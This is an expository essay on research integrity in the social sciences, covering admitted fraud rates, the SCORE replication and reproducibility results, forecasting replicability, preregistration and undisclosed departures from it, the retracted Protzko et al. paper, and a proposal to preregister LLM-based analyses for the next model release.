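Researchers admit to fraud less often than to questionable practices. In a 2021 meta-analysis by Yu Xie and colleagues, 1.9 percent of researchers admitted to fabrication and 3.3 percent to falsification. Many more said they had seen colleagues fabricate (12.4 percent) or falsify (10.3 percent), but several people can witness the same case. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which about 6,800 researchers completed in 2020, found slightly higher rates of admitted fraud, at a little over 4 percent each for fabrication and falsification in the preceding three years. It used a method in which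 a random device sometimes determines the answer, so a yes doesn't incriminate the respondent. About half of the respondents said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices over the same period. Those practices went well beyond statistics, so the figure is weak evidence of how common p-hacking is.

Mixing the categories can produce alarming numbers. In 2012 a Dutch newspaper reported in a headline that one in ten psychologists falsifies research data. The American survey had estimated 9 percent by combining the 1.7 percent who admitted it with respondents' guesses about their colleagues. Fiedler and Schwarz doubt that such guesses contain much information. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how common each practice was across all hypothesis tests. The answers should have been far lower than estimates of how many researchers had ever used the practice,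 but they were almost the same.

### Too kind a word, or too harsh

Calling a practice "questionable" can excuse too much. The word suggests that the damage is mild and that reasonable people might still defend the practice, which is true of removing an outlier but hard to maintain for hiding the main outcome of a drug trial. Carney and the journal that published her paper seem to have reasoned this way. In Retraction Watch's *Yes, “power pose” study is flawed, but shouldn’t be retracted* (2016), she said that retraction was for fake data or falsified analysis. The journal's editor, Stephen Lindsay, thought the evidence weak but declined to retract the paper for that reason alone. Carney's standard depended on the author's conduct, whereas the Committee on Publication Ethics advised journals to consider retraction when they had clear evidence that findings were unreliable, whether because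 of misconduct or honest error.

Adam Marcus of Retraction Watch told Motherboard that there were too many unverifiable results for journals to retract them all, and a failed replication does not prove that the original authors did anything wrong. But as long as retraction implies fraud, honest researchers will resist it to protect their reputations, and flawed papers will stay in circulation.

People can also use the word to accuse too many researchers. Schimmack considers several items on the standard list trivial. He writes that rounding a p-value of 0.054 down to 0.05 is silly but doesn't distort later estimates of the effect, because the reported effect size stays the same. He also doubts that HARKing matters much by itself, since a researcher's expectations can't change the data. Fiedler and Schwarz fear that calling these practices normal will make them more common, because people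 tend to do what they believe everyone else does. A young researcher who hears that 94 percent of psychologists have done something questionable may conclude that she would be naive not to do the same.

Both problems shrink if the label applies to what a researcher did in a particular study rather than to the researcher. Others can check the claim "This paper reports two of the five outcomes measured", and the paper's author can accept it without confessing to anything. Journals can then correct the paper, and readers can discount it, straight away. Whether the author deserves training, a reprimand or dismissal depends on what she knew, which can take longer to investigate.

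## What the replication projects found

Repeating a memory training study can help show whether the training works without establishing the psychologist's motives. Researchers distinguish three kinds of check. A reproduction applies the same analysis to the same data, while a robustness check applies other reasonable analyses to that data. A replication tests the same question with new data, so it is the most direct check on a result that may be significant only because the researcher was lucky or searched for a significant result.

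Failed replications became famous in 2015, when Brian Nosek and a large group of colleagues, the Open Science Collaboration, reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies that three journals had published in 2008. If the original effects had been accurate, about 92 percent of the replications should have succeeded, according to Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* Only 36 percent of the significant results were significant again in the same direction. A year later, a project on 18 economics experiments had the same expected success rate, and 61 percent replicated.

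### SCORE

Nosek also helped lead a much larger effort called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the agency wanted software that could give each published claim something like a credit score, and that researchers first needed to know which claims held up in order to build it.

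*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the replications. The programme drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. The selection after that was not random, because each paper needed a team with the right skills and enough money. Teams finished work on only 164 papers, covering 274 claims. Psychology made up 24 percent of the sample but 35 percent of the completed replications. Expensive studies were harder to repeat, and nobody knows whether they would have replicated more or less often.

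Each team wrote a plan before the work began, and independent reviewers criticised it, as did an author of the original paper if one was willing. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used. Every claim they tested was a positive result.

Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated, with a margin of error from 44 to 55 percent, by the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 40 percent showed no significant effect, and almost 10 percent showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Success rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63 percent in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be chance.

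The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so for the median effect that share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent.

Given that shrinkage, the 49 percent success rate is roughly what SCORE would have found if every original effect had been real but two and a half times too big. The median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate, but only about a 45 percent chance of detecting one 40 percent as large. SCORE would also have found a rate near one half if half the original effects had been accurate and the rest nonexistent, but the sizes of the replicated effects make that unlikely.

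### Thirteen ways to count a success

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3. The criteria can give different results for the same replication. Suppose the memory psychologist published her gap of 2.0 words, and another laboratory repeats the study with 200 people per group instead of 50. The new gap is 0.8 words, with a standard error of half a word.

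| Criterion | SCORE papers that met it | The memory replication |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new data combined give a significant effect | 75% | Succeeds: about 1 word, p = 0.02 |
| The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting | 69% | Succeeds |
| The new effect is significant in the same direction | 49% | Fails: p = 0.11 |
| The new estimate lies within the original's 95 percent confidence interval | 39% | Succeeds: 0.1 to 3.9 words |
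| The original estimate lies within the replication's 95 percent confidence interval | 29% | Fails: −0.2 to 1.8 words |

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Small studies have wide intervals, so a replication's estimate can easily fall within the original's interval. The original estimate is much less likely to fall within the narrower interval of a larger replication. The last two criteria also count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original. Combining the data makes success more likely because it includes the original results, which SCORE chose for being positive.

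No criterion is clearly the right one. Someone deciding whether to pay for the training needs to know that 0.8 is far below 2.0, but a theorist who predicted only some benefit may not care. When SCORE's teams judged for themselves whether a finding had replicated, they almost always used statistical significance.

### Rerunning the original analyses

Reproducing a result should be much easier than replicating it, since the data already exist. But Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, could get data from authors for only 24 percent of 600 SCORE papers. They rebuilt the datasets for some others from public sources. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 54 percent reproduced precisely and 74 percent at least approximately. "Approximately" meant that every number came within 15 percent of the printed one and every p-value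 within 0.05, so a printed p-value of 0.04 and a recalculated one of 0.08 could count as a match.

Papers were much more likely to reproduce when their data and code had been shared. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 77 percent of papers with both reproduced precisely. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, 11 percent did. Some of those failures will be due to analysts' mistakes or vague descriptions in the papers. Careful researchers may also be more willing to share, so their care could explain part of the difference. Either way, the figures should improve as more journals require data sharing. Western University of Health Sciences' *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* notes that 52 percent of the journals did so in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2018.

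Reproduction catches slips in code and transcription but does little to detect selection. Rerunning the analysis on the memory psychologist's file of 99 volunteers, for example, would give exactly the same result. SCORE's robustness study comes closer to addressing selection. Its independent analysts chose their own methods, and about a quarter of their reanalyses did not support the original conclusion.

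### Forecasting which claims will replicate

If people can tell in advance which findings will fail, the warning signs must be visible in the papers. SCORE collected predictions in two ways. Replication Markets paid participants for accurate survey answers and let them trade on the outcomes, while the repliCATS project had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76 and 78 percent for the two, but those come from the best of several scoring methods for each group. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 73 and 68 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts, so a single claim moves the rate by almost 3 points.

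Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that three AI systems from SCORE roughly matched the spread of human judgements but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

Newer prediction systems have done better, though unevenly. A public competition scored teams by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, and all 15 did in the second. In the third, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour, 8 of 15 teams beat it, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Claims that the software rated in the top fifth replicated 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the bottom fifth. These ratings could help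 researchers decide which studies to repeat first, but about two in five of the top-rated claims still failed to replicate.

### How much do questionable practices explain?

P-hacking by the original researchers would explain the failed replications and shrunken effects, since the replicators had fixed their analyses in advance and could not p-hack. Several other explanations also fit these results.

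One reason replications can fail is low power in the original studies, combined with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Vu gives an example without misbehaviour. Many researchers study a drug whose true effect is 2.5 standard errors. Their estimates scatter around 2.5, but the significant ones average 2.99 because the low estimates have dropped out. Replicators then choose samples large enough to detect an effect of the published size 90 percent of the time. The true effect is usually smaller than that, so they succeed only 77 percent of the time.

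The 77 percent figure stays the same whether journals print every result, only the significant ones, or mostly the null ones, because the replication rate counts only results that were originally significant, and hiding the others doesn't alter them. This is surprising, given how much unpublished studies distort a literature in other ways. Vu acknowledges, however, that journals that reject null results may drive researchers to p-hack, which could change the figure.

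Vu then estimated how often the findings in the 2015 and 2016 projects should have replicated, using only the original results and the replicators' rules for choosing sample sizes. The model predicted a rate of 60 percent for economics, where the actual rate was 61 percent, and 54 percent for psychology, where the actual rate was 36 percent. Low power and regression to the mean thus account for the whole shortfall in economics and for 38 points of the 56-point shortfall in psychology.

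P-hacking could explain the other 18 points, but so could poor measurement or effects that differ between settings. P-hacking may also account for some of the 38 points, since a researcher who tries analyses until one falls just below 0.05 gets much the same p-value as an honest researcher who got lucky with a small study.

Vu and Faridani (2026) calculate in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that a result in experimental economics with p = 0.05 has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding in a replication of the same size, and that a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80 percent chance. Even if the original estimate were exactly right, the replication would succeed only half the time, because its result would be equally likely to land above or below the significance threshold. The chance is lower than that because most estimates with p = 0.05 are too high.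 Vu and Faridani's forecasts, which use little more than the original p-values, had smaller errors than prediction markets did. This is strong evidence that weak results fail to replicate, but it doesn't show how the results came to be weak.

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that replication rates also depend on the share of tested ideas that are true. Fields that test many unlikely ideas, such as drug discovery, will have low replication rates.

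Defenders of the original studies often argue instead that the effect is real but depends on the setting, which is sometimes plausible. Tyner and colleagues ask what a present-day team should do with a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. The team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something about why the effect occurred. If differences in setting explain the failed replications, close copies should succeed more often than loose ones, and results from different places should vary by more than chance. SCORE's teams recorded how their studies departed from the originals, but Tyner and colleagues did not test whether those departures were associated with failure.

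SCORE contains one hint that something besides luck and p-hacking affected the results. If an effect doesn't exist, a replication should find a significant result in the opposite direction 2.5 percent of the time, but in SCORE this happened for nearly 10 percent of papers. Some effects may reverse from one setting to another, some original studies may have found an effect in the wrong direction, and someone may have made a mistake in the analysis.

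The last possible explanation is that the replicators made mistakes. If mistakes explained most failures, careful and well-powered replications should mostly succeed. SCORE's replications had outside review and used the original materials where possible, but about half still failed. Their average power to detect the original effects was about 93 percent, so if those effects had been accurate, small samples could explain only about 7 percentage points of the 51 percent failure rate. Unnoticed errors are harder to rule out.

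Papers that contain their own replications allow a sharper test of p-hacking. A finding that an author has already repeated should be more likely to hold up in an independent replication than one that appears once, but not by much if authors can p-hack the repeat or leave failed repeats unpublished. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* reports no such increase. This is evidence for questionable practices, among which the paper includes leaving studies unpublished, but it doesn't quantify them.

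Replication projects cannot determine exactly how much each cause contributed to the failures, because replicators see the published estimate and the new one but not the analyses that the original researcher discarded. Small samples and p-hacking also encourage each other. Larger samples or analyses fixed in advance might each have prevented many of the same failures, so the shares attributed to each cause need not add up to 100 percent. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that low power alone would have caused a large part of the problem, and that something else also contributed in psychology.

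### Signs of improvement

SCORE's papers are from 2009 to 2018, and psychology has changed since. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined p-values in 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. In every branch of the field, a smaller share of significant results now have weak p-values, between 0.01 and 0.05. Samples have also grown. The median in social psychology rose from 80–100 participants to about 250, according to Bogdan's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*.

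Bigger samples are an improvement, but Bogdan measured published p-values, and some forms of p-hacking produce strong ones. The strength of p-values also depends on the topic. Questionnaire studies of personality tend to give stronger results than memory experiments, which cost more per participant. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities publish the weakest p-values, and about two-thirds of that pattern seems to come from their preference for laborious and subtle topics.

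Transparent Replications repeats recent studies chosen at random from top psychology journals. Of the first 12 studies it repeated, 10 mostly or completely replicated, whereas psychologists in a survey had expected 55 percent to replicate. The project's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* attributes one failure to low power and the other to an odd feature of the original sample, and reports no clear case of p-hacking.

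With only 12 studies, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. The project also argues that p-hacking has declined, because finding none in 12 studies would be very unlikely if 40 percent of studies were still p-hacked. But the 40 percent figure assumes that p-hacking caused most of the failures in older projects, which Vu's results make doubtful. Some bad habits remained. Only two of the seven preregistered studies followed their plans without undisclosed changes, and seven of the 12 papers made a sound result look more important than it was, which the project calls importance hacking.

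In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) analysed 16 collections of results from about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. Because most effects are probably not exactly zero, they asked whether studies got the direction of an effect right, rather than whether the effect was real. For a result that only just reaches significance, they estimate a 30 to 44 percent chance that an identical study would also be significant, and an 85 to 97 percent chance that the result has the correct direction. A field can therefore have a poor replication rate even when most of its significant findings have the correct direction.

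This helps correct the idea that half of social science is false, but getting the sign right is a weak test. Training that adds only a tenth of a word would pass it. Precognition and songs that change people's ages don't exist, so their effects have no correct sign. The percentages also come from a model that accounts for journals favouring significant results but not for p-hacking, and van Zwet and colleagues don't extend their optimism to studies that readers have good reason to distrust. SCORE's results are also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If nearly all significant findings had the right sign, and the effects were the same everywhere, far fewer than 10 percent of replications should have been significant in the opposite direction.

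### What a failure says about the original researchers

How much a failed replication counts against a finding depends on how large the replication was. For an economics experiment with p = 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the initial probability that the true effect is close to zero at 16 percent. A replication of the same size succeeds about 25 percent of the time overall, but only about 3 percent of the time if the effect is close to zero. After a failure, the probability of a near-zero effect is

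0.16 × 0.97 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21.

After a success it is

0.16 × 0.03 / 0.25 ≈ 0.02.

So a successful replication is strong evidence that the effect is real, but a failed one hardly changes the odds. If the replication is much larger, a failure is stronger evidence against the effect, because the study would probably have detected any effect large enough to be useful.

It still provides almost no evidence about conduct. An honest psychologist who got a lucky result from a small study and a colleague who p-hacked her way to the same figure can expect equally disappointing replications. A successful replication doesn't clear anyone either. If the training had really added 2 words, a large replication would probably have succeeded even though the psychologist had deleted her volunteer's data.

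It would be more troubling if many findings from one laboratory failed to replicate, though very small samples could also cause that. Finding out what researchers did requires seeing their records or hearing it from them, as in the cases of Wansink and Carney.

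## Preregistration

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan for a study, which researchers usually file in a public registry before the study begins. If the psychologist had preregistered her rules for excluding volunteers from the memory study, any reader could have seen that deleting the man who recalled 7 words broke them. She could still depart from the plan if it turned out to be bad. For example, if several volunteers misunderstood the task, she could leave them out, but she should tell readers that she decided this afterwards. If she didn't, a reader could find out by comparing the plan with the paper.

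### What a plan has to specify

A minimal entry in a registry gives the research question, the main outcome and the intended number of participants. A pre-analysis plan adds the exact analyses, including how the researcher will clean the data, whom she will exclude and which covariates she will use. Psychologists generally expect a preregistration to contain such a plan, but economists do not. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials, which opened in 2013, requires very little detail. Researchers may attach a plan, and about half do, but nobody checks its quality, according to Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

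| Practice | Minimal entry | Full pre-analysis plan |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the main outcome | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| HARKing | Exposes it if the entry states a hypothesis | Exposes it |
| Optional stopping | Exposes it if the entry fixes the sample size | Exposes it |
| Dropping outliers or adding covariates | No protection | Exposes it |
| Forking paths | Rules out a change of main outcome | Rules out every choice that the plan covers |
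| Leaving the study unpublished | Leaves a public trace of the study | Leaves a public trace of the study |
| Inventing data | No protection | No protection |

Neither kind of record can make a journal publish a null result. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, are meant to solve that problem.

How much a plan rules out depends on its wording. Brodeur and colleagues found entries that listed the measure as "health outcomes" rather than something stricter, such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". If the psychologist had registered only the prediction that training improves memory, she could have tested memory for words, faces, numbers and stories and reported whichever worked. Suppose she had instead committed to testing 50 people per group, comparing the average number of words recalled from a list of 40, including everyone who took the final test, and calling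 the result significant if p was below 0.05. Her result would then be p = 0.09, and she could not reach 0.04 without visibly departing from the plan.

The stricter plan also specifies what she would have done with different data, which is the question Gelman and Loken raise. Readers no longer have to trust her sincere belief that she would have run the same test.

Vague entries can make researchers look more faithful to their plans than they were. An entry that lists "business practices" as an outcome covers almost anything they might later measure about a business. In Brodeur and colleagues' sample, 74 percent of the estimates in papers with vague entries concerned an outcome that the entry covered, compared with 68 percent in papers with specific ones.

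### Has preregistration reduced selective reporting?

If preregistration stops researchers from picking whichever outcome worked, positive results should become rarer when it is introduced. They became much rarer in large American heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements that were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

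Researchers had registered all 25 later trials on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize, they could have reported 12 to 14 of the trials as successes, depending on whether the 12 included the two that succeeded on their declared main outcome. That is 48 to 56 percent, close to the rate before 2000.

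Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Newer trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos | Unlikely: 60 percent used placebos before 2000 and 64 percent afterwards |
| Companies became less involved | Unlikely: 23 of the 25 later trials had some company support |
| Journals published more null results | Unlikely: nearly all trials of this size were published in any case |
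| Fewer good drugs were available | Unlikely: earlier studies had already tested nearly all of the treatments |
| Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less room for benefit | Possible |
| The institute took a more direct part in running trials | Possible: it did so in nearly 80 percent of the later ones |

The trials also changed in the kind of outcome they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to change than rates of death or heart attack. This explains only part of the drop, because among trials whose main outcome was death or another clinical event, such as a stroke, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

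The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the theory. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Those entries can't have been filed before the trials began, although the researchers may well have fixed the main outcomes in private protocols. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Most large trials also fail to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

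Comparing trials from the same years avoids some of these difficulties. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan. They then calculated what share of the results close to the significance threshold were significant, since a small amount of p-hacking could have pushed these results across it.

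Registration by itself made no meaningful difference. The share was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). By a separate estimate, significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones among preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among the others.

Plans appeared to help. Among preregistered trials, the share of results just past the 0.05 threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a plan than in those without. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely as nonsignificant ones to be published when trials had a plan, compared with 2.09 times when they didn't. But when Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with trials that were not preregistered, the difference near the threshold was not significant. The trials with a plan may therefore look good partly because preregistered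 trials without one look unusually bad. The team had not preregistered this part of its analysis and called it exploratory. It also warned that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, presumably because some researchers would write them only to satisfy the rule.

In psychology, where a preregistration is supposed to include a plan, the results are more disappointing. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or a journal's badge for preregistering, each with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. On average, 69 percent of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68 percent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36, measured as correlations), but the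 difference was not significant.

The preregistered studies had a median sample of 216 people, compared with 116 in the non-preregistered studies, and 55 percent of them had used a power calculation to choose their sample size, compared with 23 percent. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives. But when van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size, the two groups still had about the same share of positive results.

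Earlier comparisons had found large differences. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, reported a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered psychology papers, less than half the 0.36 in other papers. Some of their preregistered papers were registered reports, which van den Akker and colleagues left out, but these made up only 16 of 89 and had effects similar in size to the rest. The choice of comparison papers probably matters more. Schäfer and Schwarz drew theirs from journals across all of psychology, so the preregistered papers may have covered topics with smaller effects.

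In the matched study, van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups of papers. In preregistered papers, they counted the results that corresponded to registered hypotheses. Other papers have no such list, so they counted every result except checks and those labelled exploratory. This probably lowered the share of positive results in those papers by including some that the authors had not considered important. The study is therefore weak evidence that preregistration does nothing, but it does make a large effect on published psychology harder to believe. In both this study and Brodeur and colleagues', researchers also chose whether to preregister, and those who did may already have been more careful.

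### Undisclosed departures from the plan

One reason for weak results could be that researchers don't follow the plans they write. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. The journal had awarded the badges without reviewing the plans. Of 38 plans, they set aside four whose final version they could not identify and seven that lacked basic details, including six with no statistical analysis.

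Claesen and colleagues could compare 27 studies with their preregistered plans. Two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the rules for excluding people in 12 and the sample size in 5. These counts are probably conservative, because Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to show whether the study had followed it.

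Many changes to a preregistered plan are harmless or even improvements. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake and explained this in the paper. Another team excluded eight people under its registered rule and four more who had clearly ignored the instructions, then reported that including the four did not change the results. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own preregistration by dropping predictions of no effect, and reported the result both ways (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98). Readers can easily judge changes reported like this, and the memory psychologist's exclusion would not hold up if it were reported the same way.

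Departures from preregistered plans remain common. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of the preregistered sports science articles it examined reported hypotheses that were not in the preregistration. It also cites an analysis of 459 psychology studies, of which 52 percent left out a registered hypothesis and 57 percent added an unregistered one. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that only four of the papers it checked, 28 percent of its sample, had either followed the plan or disclosed every change.

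Peer reviewers seldom catch any of this. *The Uptake of Preregistration* covers 201 preregistered articles in PLOS journals, which publish their reviews. Only 18 percent of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10 percent discussed how it related to the paper. Comparing a paper with its registration is slow, and the COMPare team spent up to seven hours on each medical trial it checked. Software such as *RegCheck* (2026), which shows the two side by side, may make this quicker.

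Statisticians have also tried to correct for departures from preregistered plans. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats an unplanned analysis as a form of selective reporting, because the decision to report it may depend on the data. The correction depends on how surprising the result is compared with the other results the researcher would have reported. Suppose the psychologist would have mentioned an unplanned analysis only if its p-value was below 0.05. If training does nothing, 5 percent of such analyses will have p-values below 0.05 and 4 percent will have p-values below 0.04. So 80 percent of the results she would have mentioned would be at least as strong as p = 0.04, and the corrected p-value for that result is 0.8. If she would have reported the analysis whatever it showed, no correction is necessary. The method requires an accurate description of her reporting rule, which she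 may not know herself.

### The paper on rigour that lost its preregistration

In November 2023 the psychologist John Protzko and his co-authors published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. His co-authors included Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories spent six years on the project. Each made new discoveries in pilot studies, tested the most promising ones again in large preregistered studies, and passed them to the other laboratories to replicate. There were 16 discoveries in all.

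The paper reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded, compared with 30 to 70 percent in other projects, according to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor* (2024), a news report in *Science*. The effects were on average 97 percent as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. The paper credited preregistration, large samples and openness about methods, and stated that its own analyses were preregistered. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* (2023) presented the result as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* soon cited the paper to support the statement that preregistration and similar practices can "drastically increase the replication rate".

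Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked for the preregistration of the main analysis but could not find it. They wrote to the authors, who answered promptly but after a week could not say whether one existed. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) recounts the exchange. Bak-Coleman and Devezer then argued in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) that the project had not set out to study replicability. Its original question was whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. The project found no such decline, and the published paper was about replicability instead.

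This looks like outcome switching in a paper that recommends preregistration, the main remedy for it. The individual experiments were preregistered, but the analysis across all 16, on which the headline claim rested, was not. This matters because a project's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined, as the SCORE teams found. Anyone who chooses a criterion after seeing the data can choose a flattering one without realising it.

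The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice listed the missing preregistration, the misstatement of what the project was designed to test, the selection of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, gave her own reasons in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly* (2024). She found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilot studies, though the paper claimed they existed. She also found the paper inconsistent about whether an "original discovery" meant a pilot result or the later confirmatory one.

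The authors accepted part of this. "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors," they wrote in a response quoted by Hill (2024) in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*. But they contested some of the other objections and planned to submit a new version. They had never thought of the two research questions as separate, since they expected effects to decline only where research practices were poor. The Center for Open Science had been fairly careful not to overstate the claim, describing the work as a test of whether high replicability was possible in principle and saying that the project could not show which practices were responsible.

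One of the two critics replied beneath Hullman's post that this was more than an embarrassing mistake, because the conclusions did not match the study's design. Gelman was more forgiving in the same comments, pointing out that journals would have to retract a huge number of papers if unsupported causal claims and missing preregistrations were sufficient grounds, so this paper had been held to a higher standard than most. Another reader was uneasy that the journal had retracted the paper over problems its own reviewers had raised before publication.

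The misstatement about preregistration was enough to justify a retraction, or at least a prominent correction, whatever the authors had intended. The replications themselves may be sound. But even a flawless preregistration would not have let the paper show that rigorous methods caused the high success rate, because the project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, and the participating laboratories chose by their own criteria which pilot results to carry forward.

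### Registering after looking

Checking a paper against its plan assumes that the researcher wrote the plan before seeing the data. The time stamp shows when she filed the plan but not when she first saw the data. If she already has them, she can try ten analyses, register the one that worked and then report it as if she had run it only after registering. She could also file several plans and cite only the one that succeeded, especially if the registry lets her keep entries private for a while. In either case, a reader would find that the paper matches the plan perfectly.

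Researchers who write their plan before analysing their data can't easily prove it. Brodeur and colleagues wrote theirs after collecting the test statistics but, they say, before analysing them or recording which trials were preregistered. They had no definite proof of that order, so they asked readers to treat the study as exploratory.

Preregistration is most reliable when researchers register before the data exist. This is harder when the data come from a language model (an AI system that produces text), because anyone can run the model cheaply at any time. A researcher might use a model to classify thousands of documents, reword the instructions until the classifications support her hypothesis, and only then preregister the wording.

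Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researcher can experiment as much as she likes on existing models, but she can't tune her instructions to an unreleased one. Her plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule.

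They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The answer was presumably none, since the reviews were older than the widely available language models. The second was how often, in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, the second day had fewer calories, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of instructions and settings) on 20 models. They counted a configuration as hacked if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. A configuration hacked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

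Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first suitable model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had been hacked on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. The team disclosed that the plan had not listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models. Using it did not make the result look stronger, because all five configurations hacked on the last listed model also failed on Grok 4.20.

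The threshold makes these figures look less impressive for the diaries. A coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31 percent of attempts. A hacked configuration that gave no advantage on the next model would therefore fail about 69 percent of the time, and the observed failure rate was 73 percent. So the protocol seems to have removed most of the benefit of searching, which is its purpose, but it can't remove chance. A proper significance test would have required the model to pick the second day at least 59 percent of the time.

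The protocol also leaves the documents unchanged. If the second day happened by chance to have fewer calories in most of the 100 pairs, an accurate new model would reproduce the misleading result. Detecting that would require new diaries. The protocol's other drawbacks are small. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited about two weeks on average for the next model, and in the team's tests the protocol detected real effects about as well as rerunning the old model did.

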